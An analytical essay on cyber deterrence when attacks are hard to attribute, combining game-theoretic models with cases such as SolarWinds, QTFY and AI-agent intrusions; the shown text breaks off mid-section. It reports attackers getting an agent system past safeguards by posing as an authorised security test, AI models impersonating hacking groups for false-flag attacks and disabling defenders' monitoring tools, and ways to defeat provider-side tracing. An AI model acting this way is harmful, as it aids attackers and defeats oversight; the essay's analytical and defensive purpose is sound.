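# Deterrence and escalation when attacks are hard to attribute

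## Why deterrence depends on knowing who attacked

Deterrence means trying to keep an adversary from attacking by changing what it expects an attack to bring. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to retaliate after an attack. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so there is little point in trying. The distinction goes back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Yamashita applies Snyder's theory to NATO in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

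Denial works whoever the attacker is. A well-patched computer can keep out an intruder its owner never identifies. Punishment needs a specific target, so a threat of punishment depends on attribution, which means deciding who is responsible for an attack. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that attribution is easy and reliable for a massive nuclear strike. Attacks on computer networks, sabotage and other covert acts are harder to attribute.

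Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American military networks in the early 2000s. The hackers took helicopter specifications, the Air Force's flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the culprits might have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another state that had made the intrusions look as if they came from China. The United States did not retaliate.

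### The basic condition

A government that considers an attack has something to gain and something to fear. The threat of punishment holds it back when

gain < penalty × (chance of punishment if it attacks − chance of punishment if it does not)

The part in brackets matters most because the threat works through how much attacking *increases* the chance of punishment. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives this condition from a game between one defender and several possible attackers.

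Suppose that stealing the plans for an aircraft is worth 30 units to an attacker, and that retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. The victim retaliates after 40 per cent of such thefts and never when there has been no theft. The expected penalty for stealing is then 40, so the attacker is deterred. If the attacker gets better at hiding and the chance of retaliation falls to 20 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 20 and the attacker gains by stealing, even though the victim's weapons are as powerful as before. To restore deterrence by threats alone, the victim would have to raise the penalty above 150. That is risky when the victim is unsure who the culprit is, because the victim will sometimes impose the larger penalty on the wrong party.

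Punishing the innocent can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the victim still punishes 40 per cent of real thefts, but also retaliates 15 per cent of the time when nobody has attacked, because it mistakes accidents for attacks. Attacking now raises the suspect's chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points. The expected extra penalty is 25, less than the gain of 30, so the theft is worthwhile again. If a state expects the same punishment whether or not it attacks, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

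Baliga and colleagues show that blame for somebody else's attack does not have this effect. A state runs the same risk of being blamed for a third party's attack whether or not it attacks, so the risk cancels out when it compares the two options. This result assumes that attacks come one at a time, or that the costs of separate attacks and reprisals simply add up. If the victim would retaliate against a given suspect only once, a state already facing retaliation for another's attack would have less to lose by attacking too.

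Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, a study of how an alliance should vote on retaliation, uses a simpler condition. The adversary attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain from attacking and C is the harm it suffers from retaliation. With the figures above, the threshold is 30/130, or about 23 per cent. This is lower than the 30 per cent in the first example because Aambø assumes that retaliation also takes away the attacker's gain. The model treats mistaken retaliation, whether against the wrong culprit or after an accident, as an escalation risk that does not affect the adversary's choice. But mistaken retaliation also matters for deterrence, because a government deciding whether to attack will compare the punishment it risks by attacking with the punishment it would risk anyway.

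### False alarms, detection failures and misidentification

The 40 per cent chance of punishment in the example depends on the victim's ability both to detect the attack and to identify the attacker. If the victim notices 80 per cent of thefts, names the right culprit in half of those and always acts on its finding, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The chance is the same if it notices half of the thefts and names the right culprit in 80 per cent of those. The two cases are equivalent for the attacker, but the victim needs better investigators and informants in the first and better sensors in the second.

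Baliga and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into three kinds, any of which could occur at a container port whose cranes run on networked software. In a false alarm, a botched update stops the cranes and the government concludes that a hostile neighbour has hacked them. In a detection failure, the neighbour does hack them, but it changes the settings only enough to wear out the bearings, and the port complains to the manufacturer. In a misidentification, the government correctly concludes that the cranes were attacked but blames the neighbour for the work of a criminal gang on another continent that had rented servers in the neighbour's country.

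Baliga and colleagues give real examples of all three. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged centrifuges at the Iranian nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, its investigators first attributed a set of intrusions into Pentagon networks to Iraq. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, and the US sent a strike team there, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

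Even in hindsight, it is not always clear which error occurred, if any. In 2008 malicious code spread from a flash drive through the networks of US Central Command. Kellogg Insight lists the episode as a possible false alarm. In 2010 William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers ever (Lynn 2010, *Defending a New Domain*).

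### From the return address to degrees of confidence

Classical deterrence theorists worried about a different weakness in threats. An adversary may doubt that the victim will retaliate, because retaliation harms the victim too and does not undo the attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling therefore emphasised commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a response one might not choose after the attack. In discussing threats, he mostly assumed that the victim would know who had attacked.

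The best-known statement of this new difficulty comes from Lynn's essay: "Whereas a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not." Lynn wrote that forensic work might take months, if it succeeded at all, and that a terrorist group might own nothing worth striking in return. Attackers also often worked through hijacked servers in neutral countries. Lynn concluded that deterrence would have to rest more on denial than on retaliation, though he also held that the offence has the upper hand in cyberspace, which makes denial harder. He added that traditional arms control would probably fail there too, since weak attribution makes it almost impossible to verify compliance. A year later Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Congress that casually applying deterrence to cyberspace was a recipe for failure, because the concept came from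 settings "where attribution is assumed".

In *Untangling Attribution* (2010), Clark and Landau argued that "the attribution problem" is several problems. An investigator may need to identify a machine, a person, or a larger body such as a state, depending on the purpose. A network operator trying to stop an ongoing flood of hostile traffic needs to identify only enough of the sending machines to reduce the flood to a manageable size. A prosecutor needs to identify a person. To respond militarily, the victim needs to know which state or group to hold responsible, not which individual carried out the attack.

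Clark and Landau considered multi-stage attacks the hardest to attribute. In these, the attacker breaks into one computer, uses it to break into a second, and so on until reaching the target. The owners of the intermediate computers are also victims. Some officials wanted to redesign the internet so that every packet would identify its sender. Clark and Landau thought this would do little against such attacks and would greatly reduce privacy. They thought the main barrier was jurisdiction, because investigators have to trace the attacks across borders and some governments will not help.

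*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, uses an invented case to show that identifying the machine behind an attack may not identify the person or the party responsible. Somebody takes over a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. Her computer is being controlled from another in Greece, used by George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, the Russian security service. They did not discuss hacking, but the friend complained about some activity at a facility in San Francisco. Technical traces may lead to the machine in Greece, but they cannot prove that George was typing or show whose wishes he was serving. One could make a plausible case against Greece,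 China, the crime group or Russia. Lin considers the choice among them partly a legal and political judgement, for which states have no agreed rules.

Edwards and colleagues recount that Russia was initially blamed for a wave of attacks on Estonia's internet in 2007 but denied responsibility, and that an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity was eventually fined. The middle level, the person at the keyboard, may also be missing when the intrusion is run by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction.

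Clark and Landau wrote that retaliation requires "full certainty" about the attackers. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, dropped that standard. They criticised three common assumptions: that the internet's design makes attribution one of its most intractable problems, that investigators either solve a case or fail to, and that evidence is easy to interpret once found. They argued that attribution is a matter of degree, and that a government's results depend on its skills, its time, its range of intelligence sources and how much it has at stake. Confidence also varies within a single case. A forensic team may establish exactly how the intruder got in but still have to infer the motive and the sponsor. So uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones, and the decision to retaliate depends on the political ones.

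States have become better at identifying attackers since Lynn's essay. Lynn soon said in a speech, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ambiguous Attacks*, that the Pentagon was getting much better at it, though the process remained laborious. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that governments and companies have attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to conventional wisdom. Yet the difficulty of identifying attackers was still the standard objection to deterring cyberattacks by punishment when Blagden (2020) examined it.

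### Bayes' rule and equilibrium

If attribution comes in degrees, a victim needs a way to turn clues into a degree of belief, and the standard way is Bayes' rule. The victim multiplies how probable each explanation was before the new evidence by how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose that the hostile neighbour carries out 20 of every 100 intrusions at the port, and others carry out the remaining 80. Investigators find a certain tool on the port's computers. The neighbour's hackers leave that tool behind in 80 per cent of their intrusions, and everyone else leaves it in 10 per cent of theirs. The tool would therefore appear in 16 of the neighbour's intrusions and 8 of the others. The chance that the neighbour carried out this one is 16 out of 24, or two-thirds. This is the victim's attribution confidence,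 the probability it assigns to a given suspect being responsible after seeing the evidence. If the neighbour had been behind only 5 in every 100 intrusions, the victim's confidence after finding the same tool would have been about 30 per cent.

Attribution therefore depends on both forensic skill and, as Baliga and colleagues stress, the victim's beliefs about how often each suspect attacks. When there are several suspects, one state's aggressiveness draws suspicion away from the others. The victim also has to consider the possibility that no attack occurred, or it will mistake every false alarm for an attack.

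This makes the problem circular, because the victim's confidence depends on how often suspects attack, and how often they attack depends on when the victim retaliates. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If a victim that wants to punish only the guilty never retaliated, suspects would attack freely, nearly every alarm would be genuine, and the victim would do better to start retaliating. If it retaliated after every alarm and this deterred every suspect, the only alarms left would be false, and it would do better to stop. The equilibrium therefore lies somewhere in between, with some attacks and some retaliation. An equilibrium can still be bad for the victim. In one equilibrium of the game that Edwards and colleagues analyse, the attacker attacks and the victim says nothing.

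### Hybrid attacks

A hybrid attack is a hostile action short of open war, such as sabotage, a cyber intrusion or a drone incursion, which its sponsor usually denies. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) defines hybrid threats as the coordinated use of violent and non-violent means, below the threshold of armed conflict, to exploit an adversary's vulnerabilities and influence it. Such acts, the paper adds, are often hard to detect and attribute. For example, the soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement.

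The basic condition explains why sponsors make their attacks deniable. A sponsor that works through hired criminals, proxies or unmarked troops lowers the chance of punishment, because the police can catch an arsonist and still be unable to show who paid for the attack. Keeping the attack small also lowers the penalty. Vonk and colleagues list proportionality among the things that make a threat effective, and few governments could credibly threaten heavy reprisals over one burnt warehouse. If the arson brings its sponsor a gain of 3, a proportionate reply would impose a penalty of 10, and the chance of a reply is 20 per cent, then the expected penalty is only 2. The sponsor therefore expects to benefit from the attack and can repeat it.

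Because such activity goes on continuously, Vonk and colleagues would judge deterrence over many incidents and would not treat a single attack as proof that it had failed. They would also combine threats with reassurance, incentives and economic ties. It is very hard to tell from outside whether any of this works, because many hybrid attacks are never detected or attributed. A quiet year may mean that the adversary held back, or that the victim failed to notice the attacks.

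## How attacks are traced, and what AI agents change

Investigators trace an intrusion using evidence from the machines it passed through, the attackers' code and working habits, their choice of targets, and any informants or intercepted communications. Someone then has to judge how sure the victim can be about who was responsible. AI agents weaken some of this evidence much more than the rest.

### From the machines to the sponsor

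*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) works through the SolarWinds case. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, often state-backed group that stays hidden in its victims' networks for long periods. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that such a group had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. The updates gave the intruders access to the networks of customers who installed them, including US government agencies and large corporations.

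Investigators usually begin with infrastructure, meaning the servers, internet addresses and domain names the attacker uses to send commands and collect stolen data. They try to find out who registered or paid for these, and whether any were used in an earlier attack. To make this harder, the SolarWinds intruders spread their control traffic over many domains, generated names by algorithm and encrypted what they sent.

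The code was more helpful because programmers reuse their own work. When analysts took apart Sunburst, the program hidden in the Orion updates, they found similarities to earlier programs used by a group known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The intruders also behaved as APT29 had before, keeping quiet inside the networks for months and logging in with legitimate passwords.

Investigators also consider who would want what the attackers took. The SolarWinds targets suited a government gathering intelligence on the United States, which fitted Russia but also several other states. Rani and colleagues emphasize whether all this evidence points to the same attacker.

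Informants and intercepted communications can show which organization an attacker works for and who ordered the attack. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got inside the network of the same group, APT29, and took over a security camera that recorded who came to the room where the hackers worked, according to a 2018 investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Few governments can do that, and those that can seldom publish the results, because publishing them would show the adversary how they were obtained.

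### Stating how sure one is

US intelligence agencies express uncertainty on two scales, which are easy to confuse. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties words of likelihood to percentages: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. The other uses three levels of confidence to describe how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Under the directive, analysts are not to mix the two in one sentence.

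For cyberattacks, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined the three levels of confidence in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anyone else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but with significant gaps.

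In April 2021, four months after the SolarWinds breach was discovered, the White House blamed it on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and said that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. The agencies do not always agree. In their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign. They differed on his motive, as Rid and Buchanan would have expected. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that he had hoped to help Donald Trump by discrediting Hillary Clinton, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

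None of the three confidence levels is a probability. A government that has decided to retaliate only when it is at least 90 per cent sure cannot tell from the words "moderate confidence" whether it has met that threshold. Political leaders therefore have to estimate attribution confidence, in the sense used in game theory, from an official judgement that does not give a probability.

### What a forger can afford

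Some clues are very easy to fake. An attacker can write comments in a foreign language, set a computer's clock to another time zone, rent a server in a third country or use a tool that security firms have already published. Russian hackers did several things like this to make their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean.

Habits are harder to fake, because the forger has to keep up somebody else's way of working for as long as the operation lasts. The 2018 guide ranks them as the most important indicator because attackers find it easier to change tools than habits. Faking a choice of targets takes extra work, since the forger must break into places that are of no use to it. Evidence from human sources and intercepts is the hardest to fake. To plant it, the attacker would have to know which conversations the victim overhears and stage false ones.

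By Bayes' rule, a tool becomes weaker evidence of who attacked when other attackers use it more often. At the container port, finding the neighbour's favourite tool raised the victim's confidence in the neighbour's guilt from 20 per cent to two-thirds. Suppose the tool now leaks, and other attackers start to leave it in 40 per cent of their intrusions instead of 10. Out of 100 intrusions, it will still turn up in 16 by the neighbour, but now also in 32 by others, so finding it raises the victim's confidence only to one-third. If everyone uses the tool equally often, finding it leaves the victim's confidence at 20 per cent.

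More clues help only if they are independent. With the original figures, the tool makes the odds of the neighbour's guilt 2 to 1. A second, independent clue that is five times as common in the neighbour's intrusions as in everyone else's would raise the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. But if both clues appear in the same published report on the neighbour's hackers, a forger who copied the first will have copied the second too, so the second adds almost nothing.

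### Why attribution is better than its reputation

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that the attacks most worth deterring are also the easiest to trace. Anonymous attacks on the internet are common, but nearly all are small, and Lindsay built a formal model to explain why. A more ambitious attack needs more reconnaissance and preparation, and each step is a chance to make a revealing mistake. The victim of a serious attack will also put more effort into finding the culprit and be more willing to retaliate. And an attacker that wants a concession has to tell the victim whose demands to meet.

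An example with invented figures shows how deterrence can prevent large attacks but not small ones. Suppose a petty theft is worth 3 units to the attacker, and the victim traces 10 per cent of such thefts and punishes each of those with a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is 1, so the attacker gains by stealing. An attack on the power grid might be worth 60, but if the victim would trace it 60 per cent of the time and impose a penalty of 200, the expected penalty is 120, so the attacker leaves the grid alone. Counting incidents would suggest that deterrence had failed, because the count includes the thefts but not the grid attack that was deterred.

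The record fits Lindsay's pattern, but it could also mean that states had little reason to attack one another's power grids. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Stuxnet, for example, was among the most ambitious operations ever discovered, yet it went unrecognised for a long time.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reached a similar view in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), which examines whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear bomb and escape blame. They studied a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 97 per cent of attacks on the United States or a major US ally that killed ten or more people. They argued that tracing a group to its sponsor would also be fairly easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons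 or enough material to make them.

Their figure supports Lindsay's claim that severity helps investigators, but it applies less well to hackers for hire. Terrorists often want credit for their attacks, and a bombing leaves bodies and explosive residue in a known place. Tracing a terrorist group to its sponsor also depends on there being very few possible sponsors, whereas a hacking contractor may have a dozen customers.

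QTFY was such a contractor. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized domains used by its two platforms, QScan and QTRouter, and MeriTalk reported that this had made both inoperable. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and attacked them. QTRouter hid its users' locations by routing their traffic through commercial relay services and hijacked household devices. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published the same day by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, traced the group to a company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The company did business with units of China's Ministry of State Security, and former members of the Chinese army worked for the group. Court documents put both the ministry and the army among its customers, according to The Washington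 Times (2026).

The company's staff had been careless. An email address beginning "qtfy100" drew complaints of abuse from American organisations in 2019 and 2020, and the letters "qt" appeared repeatedly in the domain names. Parts of the software were in web directories that anyone could open. The programs people used to reach QTRouter sent distinctive identifying text with their requests. From this text, the FBI, NSA and CNMF concluded that Chinese government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan had used it, as well as the company's own staff. So an elaborate, professionally built disguise failed to hide the company or its connection to the state.

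It did hide them from the public for a long time. The advisory's timeline starts in May 2018 with a scan of the US Department of Energy. In May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations, and in June 2026 it was still probing an American election system. Lawfare reports that another Chinese-linked network, Raptor Train, ran for more than four years before its disruption in September 2024. The timeline also lists QTFY's targets without naming the customer behind each intrusion, which a government would need to know to punish the sponsor of a particular one. Losing some domains is a modest penalty after eight years of spying, so the seizure worked more as denial than as punishment.

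### One model, five disguises

Lindsay's argument depends on ambitious attacks needing a lot of skilled work, and that skill has also been a clue to who the attacker is. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) ranks attackers from states, which have large teams and deniable networks, down to thrill-seekers who run public tools they barely understand. An investigator who found patient, competent work could first suspect the attackers near the top of that ranking. If an AI agent can supply the competence, the investigator also has to consider less skilled attackers.

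In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could pass for five known hacking groups: three that belong to Russian intelligence services (APT28, APT29 and APT44), China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation attacked two simulated networks. One was an ordinary company's, and the other was more strictly divided and linked a healthcare provider and a government agency. Each imitation faced two different AI defenders in turn on each network, for a total of 20 experiments lasting about six hours each.

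The attackers broke into all ten company networks, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. On the divided network, the defence held or the attack stalled in all ten runs. For the company runs, Balassone and colleagues compared the techniques each attacker used with the public catalogue of hacking groups kept by the research organisation MITRE. The share of observed techniques that appeared in the group's real profile was 80 per cent for APT29, 71 for APT28, 64 for APT41, 60 for APT44 and 55 for Lazarus.

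From this they conclude that the imitations could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups, and that anyone with access to a model can now carry out a false flag attack. But they didn't ask any analysts to say who was behind the runs, so they didn't test whether the imitations would fool anyone. The percentages are also hard to interpret alone, because the catalogue lists many techniques that hackers of all kinds use. Interpreting a 71 per cent match with APT28 would require knowing how well the same run matched APT29, or how well an ordinary criminal's attack would match either group.

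Other results in the same study suggest that the impersonation was unsuccessful. All 20 attackers began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group they were meant to imitate. In eight of the ten company runs, they took over the defender's monitoring tool, a technique found in none of the five groups' profiles. They never broke in by targeted email, wrote their own malicious programs, encrypted their control traffic or covered their tracks. Yet code and long concealment were central to identifying APT29 in the SolarWinds case. The attackers used only 4 to 34 per cent of the relevant techniques in the groups' profiles. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator would struggle to attribute the attacks because they were too generic, and that the imitation was not especially close.

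This danger differs from the one in the paper's conclusion. A convincing disguise leads the victim to blame the wrong state, whereas a generic attack offers almost no clues from technique, so the victim's confidence about who attacked barely changes. The experiment is better evidence for the second danger, but even that evidence comes from one attacking model in one software framework, with only a preliminary check on another.

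The paper declares no competing interests, but most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defending models and supplies it to governments. Another author works for the company that provided the simulated networks.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

A real case followed within weeks. Over four days in July 2026, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records. It then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reported the attack, based on findings from Dream, an Israeli security company.

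Dream learned of the operation from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers built the system from two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got past the safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test. Dream called the attack near-autonomous but noted that such a system takes careful human preparation. Taiwan's digital ministry said the attack combined manual work with AI agents. The ministry said it came from overseas but did not mention China, according to Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026).

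The usual steps of an attribution yielded very little here. Dream published no technical indicators, such as addresses or file signatures, that others could compare with earlier attacks. The frameworks were public, and the methods were ordinary. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, pointed to login tokens that the systems accepted without checking their signatures, and passwords built from employee numbers. Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models* that Dream could not determine which AI model had done the work.

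The main clue was that the operators' notes were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream also treated the traditional characters in the archive as a clue, but Hogue-Spears pointed out that those were in the stolen files and showed only that the victim was Taiwanese. He thinks the evidence points to an operator who works in mainland Chinese and whose targets would interest Beijing, but does not identify a group or show that a state gave the orders.

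Most of the suspicion of China therefore comes from what people believed beforehand. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. A break-in at Taiwanese ministries is therefore likely to be Chinese even before anyone examines the evidence, and notes in simplified Chinese make that somewhat more likely. The notes alone would be a weak clue, because a language model writes in whatever language its user prefers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone planted the archive. But the same evidence would also fit a criminal selling personnel files, and neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government would name a culprit.

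### What the provider can see

The missing model matters because the company that runs a model can have evidence of how attackers used it. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that used its own product, Claude Code, to direct much of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the attackers' framework split a complex attack into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude agents. Each task passed through Anthropic's service under a customer account. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the company disrupted the operation and that its researchers linked it to the Chinese government.

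An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. When attackers run it on their own machines, no provider can see their instructions or close their account. If they rent the model from a hosting company, that company has records. Logs help trace an attack only if the company holding them is willing to use them. Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse. He cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malicious code.

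Identifying the AI model used in an attack would not identify the attacker. Suspected Chinese state hackers used an American model in 2025, and people anywhere can download the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Where a provider does keep logs, the right entry is hard to find, because the victim can't see which account is behind the attack and the provider has millions of conversations and doesn't know who was attacked. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the source became clear only when the victim's inquiry connected with one at OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this connection deliberately. An authorised body, such as the police, plants a signal in material that the agent is about to read. The agent passes the material to its model, and the provider searches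 its logs from those few minutes for the signal.

The signal can be as simple as an invented reference number, but an attacker can defeat that by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues instead plant a secret combination of traits that survive rewording, such as the purpose, layout and style of a web page. In their hacking test, they planted five traits and counted a session as a match if it showed at least four. This found 96.4 per cent of the marked sessions and also matched 3.6 per cent of unmarked ones. Simple rewording reduced the share of marked sessions found to 92.9 per cent. The share could fall to 71.4 per cent if the attacker knew the full list of possible traits, but not which ones the police had chosen, and rewrote each one it found. In separate runs with slightly more planted traits, this rewriting also reduced the share of hacking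 challenges the agent solved, from 39 to 17 per cent in one comparison and from 31 to 9 per cent in another.

These are good results for a first attempt, which used a small model and 15 purpose-built challenges. False matches would be a problem at scale. If 10,000 sessions were running in the time window and the same 3.6 per cent rate held, the search would return about 360 unrelated sessions along with the attacker's. Chocron and colleagues intend the list only as a starting point for human reviewers. The scheme also assumes an honest provider and does not cover agents that run entirely on the attacker's own machines, which a careful state service could choose. It would catch careless operators and criminals who want the best hosted models, but it would identify only an account, and investigators would still have to find the sponsor.

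### Does AI help the investigators as much?

Rani and colleagues expect automation to make attribution faster and more consistent, since software can compare far more files and traffic records than human analysts can. That would help reduce the delay in cases like QTFY's. But the software learns from databases of how known groups have behaved, and an imitator can read much of the same material. Balassone and colleagues also cite work by Mezzi and others in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples. Overconfidence is the most serious problem here because victims act according to how sure they are of who attacked them.

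A better reason for optimism is that agents plan in words, keep notes and store their instructions, and this material keeps leaking. Dream found the Taiwan archive that way. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another case, from July 2026, in which a hacking agent mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory. This gave researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an unusually complete view of the campaign. They could tie it to a Chinese-speaking operator with two known aliases, who had sent a single instruction over Telegram. Trend Micro used leaked conversations with an agent to establish that a group had broken into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026, and matched the group to the one in other published reports.

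Such leaks can give investigators more detail than they ever got from human hackers, who do not describe their work as they go. But this exposes only careless operators, and nobody knows how many other operations left nothing behind. An intelligence service that has read these reports will delete its AI agents' notes, or have them written in another country's language to mislead investigators.

Agents also reduce the number of people who can make a mistake or reveal something. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. QTFY gave itself away through staff, customers and business partners over eight years. If a few people with agents can do the same work in a month, investigators will have fewer informants to recruit and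 fewer conversations to intercept. In that case, the link Lindsay draws between the size of an attack and the ease of tracing it will weaken.

That link will not disappear, because a state that orders an attack still has officials who approve it and pay for it, and picks targets that serve its interests. An intelligence agency that can overhear those officials loses little when technical clues become generic. Security companies and small states lose much more, because they rely mainly on those clues. Allies and the public also lose much more, because technical clues are the evidence that a government with secret sources can most easily show them to support an accusation.

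## How several suspects shelter one another

Most of the suspicion of China in the Taiwan case came from China's record of earlier attacks. Such a record also protects other states. If Russia starts to hack American networks more often, American officials will be quicker to blame Russia for an ambiguous intrusion and slower to blame anyone else. "Anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia," the economist Sandeep Baliga told Kellogg Insight. Baliga and colleagues analyzed the consequences in a game-theoretic model published in 2020.

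### The players and what they know

The game has one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack. Otherwise nobody does. That attacker decides whether to attack. The defender doesn't see the decision, only a signal that stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the choice of target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The probability of each signal is known for an attack by each attacker and for a period without an attack. The "null signal" means business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after it. After any other signal, the defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

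Attacker i gains xᵢ from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The gain is measured relative to this penalty, so a thief who steals aircraft plans worth 30 units to it and risks a penalty of 100 has an x of 0.3. The defender loses K when somebody attacks it. If it retaliates against attacker i, it gets yᵢ when i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 when i is innocent. The benefit y may come from stopping an ongoing attack, from a reputation that discourages the next attacker, or from revenge. It is measured relative to the harm the defender suffers from punishing an innocent party, so a government that greatly fears escalation after a mistake has a low y. Baliga and colleagues assume that y is always below 1, so punishing an innocent party is a net loss, and that K is large enough for the defender to prefer no attack to one it successfully avenges.

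Only the attacker knows how much it stands to gain, and only the defender knows its own y. Each side knows how likely each of the other's possible values is.

### When to attack and when to retaliate

By the basic condition for deterrence, attacking is worthwhile when x exceeds the rise in the chance of retaliation that the attack causes. The model builds up that rise from the evidence:

cutoff for i = Σₛ (P(s | i attacks) − P(s | no attack)) × rᵢ(s)

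The sum runs over all signals s, and rᵢ(s) is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s. Suppose the defender sees signs of an attack by B after 70 per cent of B's attacks and in 2 per cent of periods without any attack, and retaliates against B half the time it sees them. B's cutoff is then (0.70 − 0.02) × 0.5 = 0.34, so B attacks whenever its gain would exceed 34 per cent of the penalty.

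The defender works out its attribution confidence by Bayes' rule:

confidence in i after s = γ pᵢ P(s | i attacks) ÷ (γ Σⱼ pⱼ P(s | j attacks) + (n − γ Σⱼ pⱼ) P(s | no attack))

Here pᵢ is the chance that attacker i attacks when it gets an opportunity. The denominator covers false alarms and attacks by all the suspects.

If the defender's confidence in i's guilt is β, retaliating brings it yᵢ with probability β and yᵢ − 1 with probability 1 − β. The average is yᵢ − (1 − β), so the defender gains by retaliating when

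confidence in i > 1 − yᵢ

The right-hand side is the defender's retaliation threshold. A defender with a y of 0.4 needs to be 60 per cent sure to retaliate, and one with a y of 0.1 needs to be 90 per cent sure. If y is always below one half, the threshold is above 50 per cent and the defender never punishes two suspects for the same attack.

K does not appear in any of these rules because the damage has already happened by the time the defender chooses. The defender weighs only the benefit of hitting the culprit against the risk of hitting somebody else. In equilibrium, its retaliation produces the same attack rates that it assumes when working out its confidence.

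### An example with two suspects

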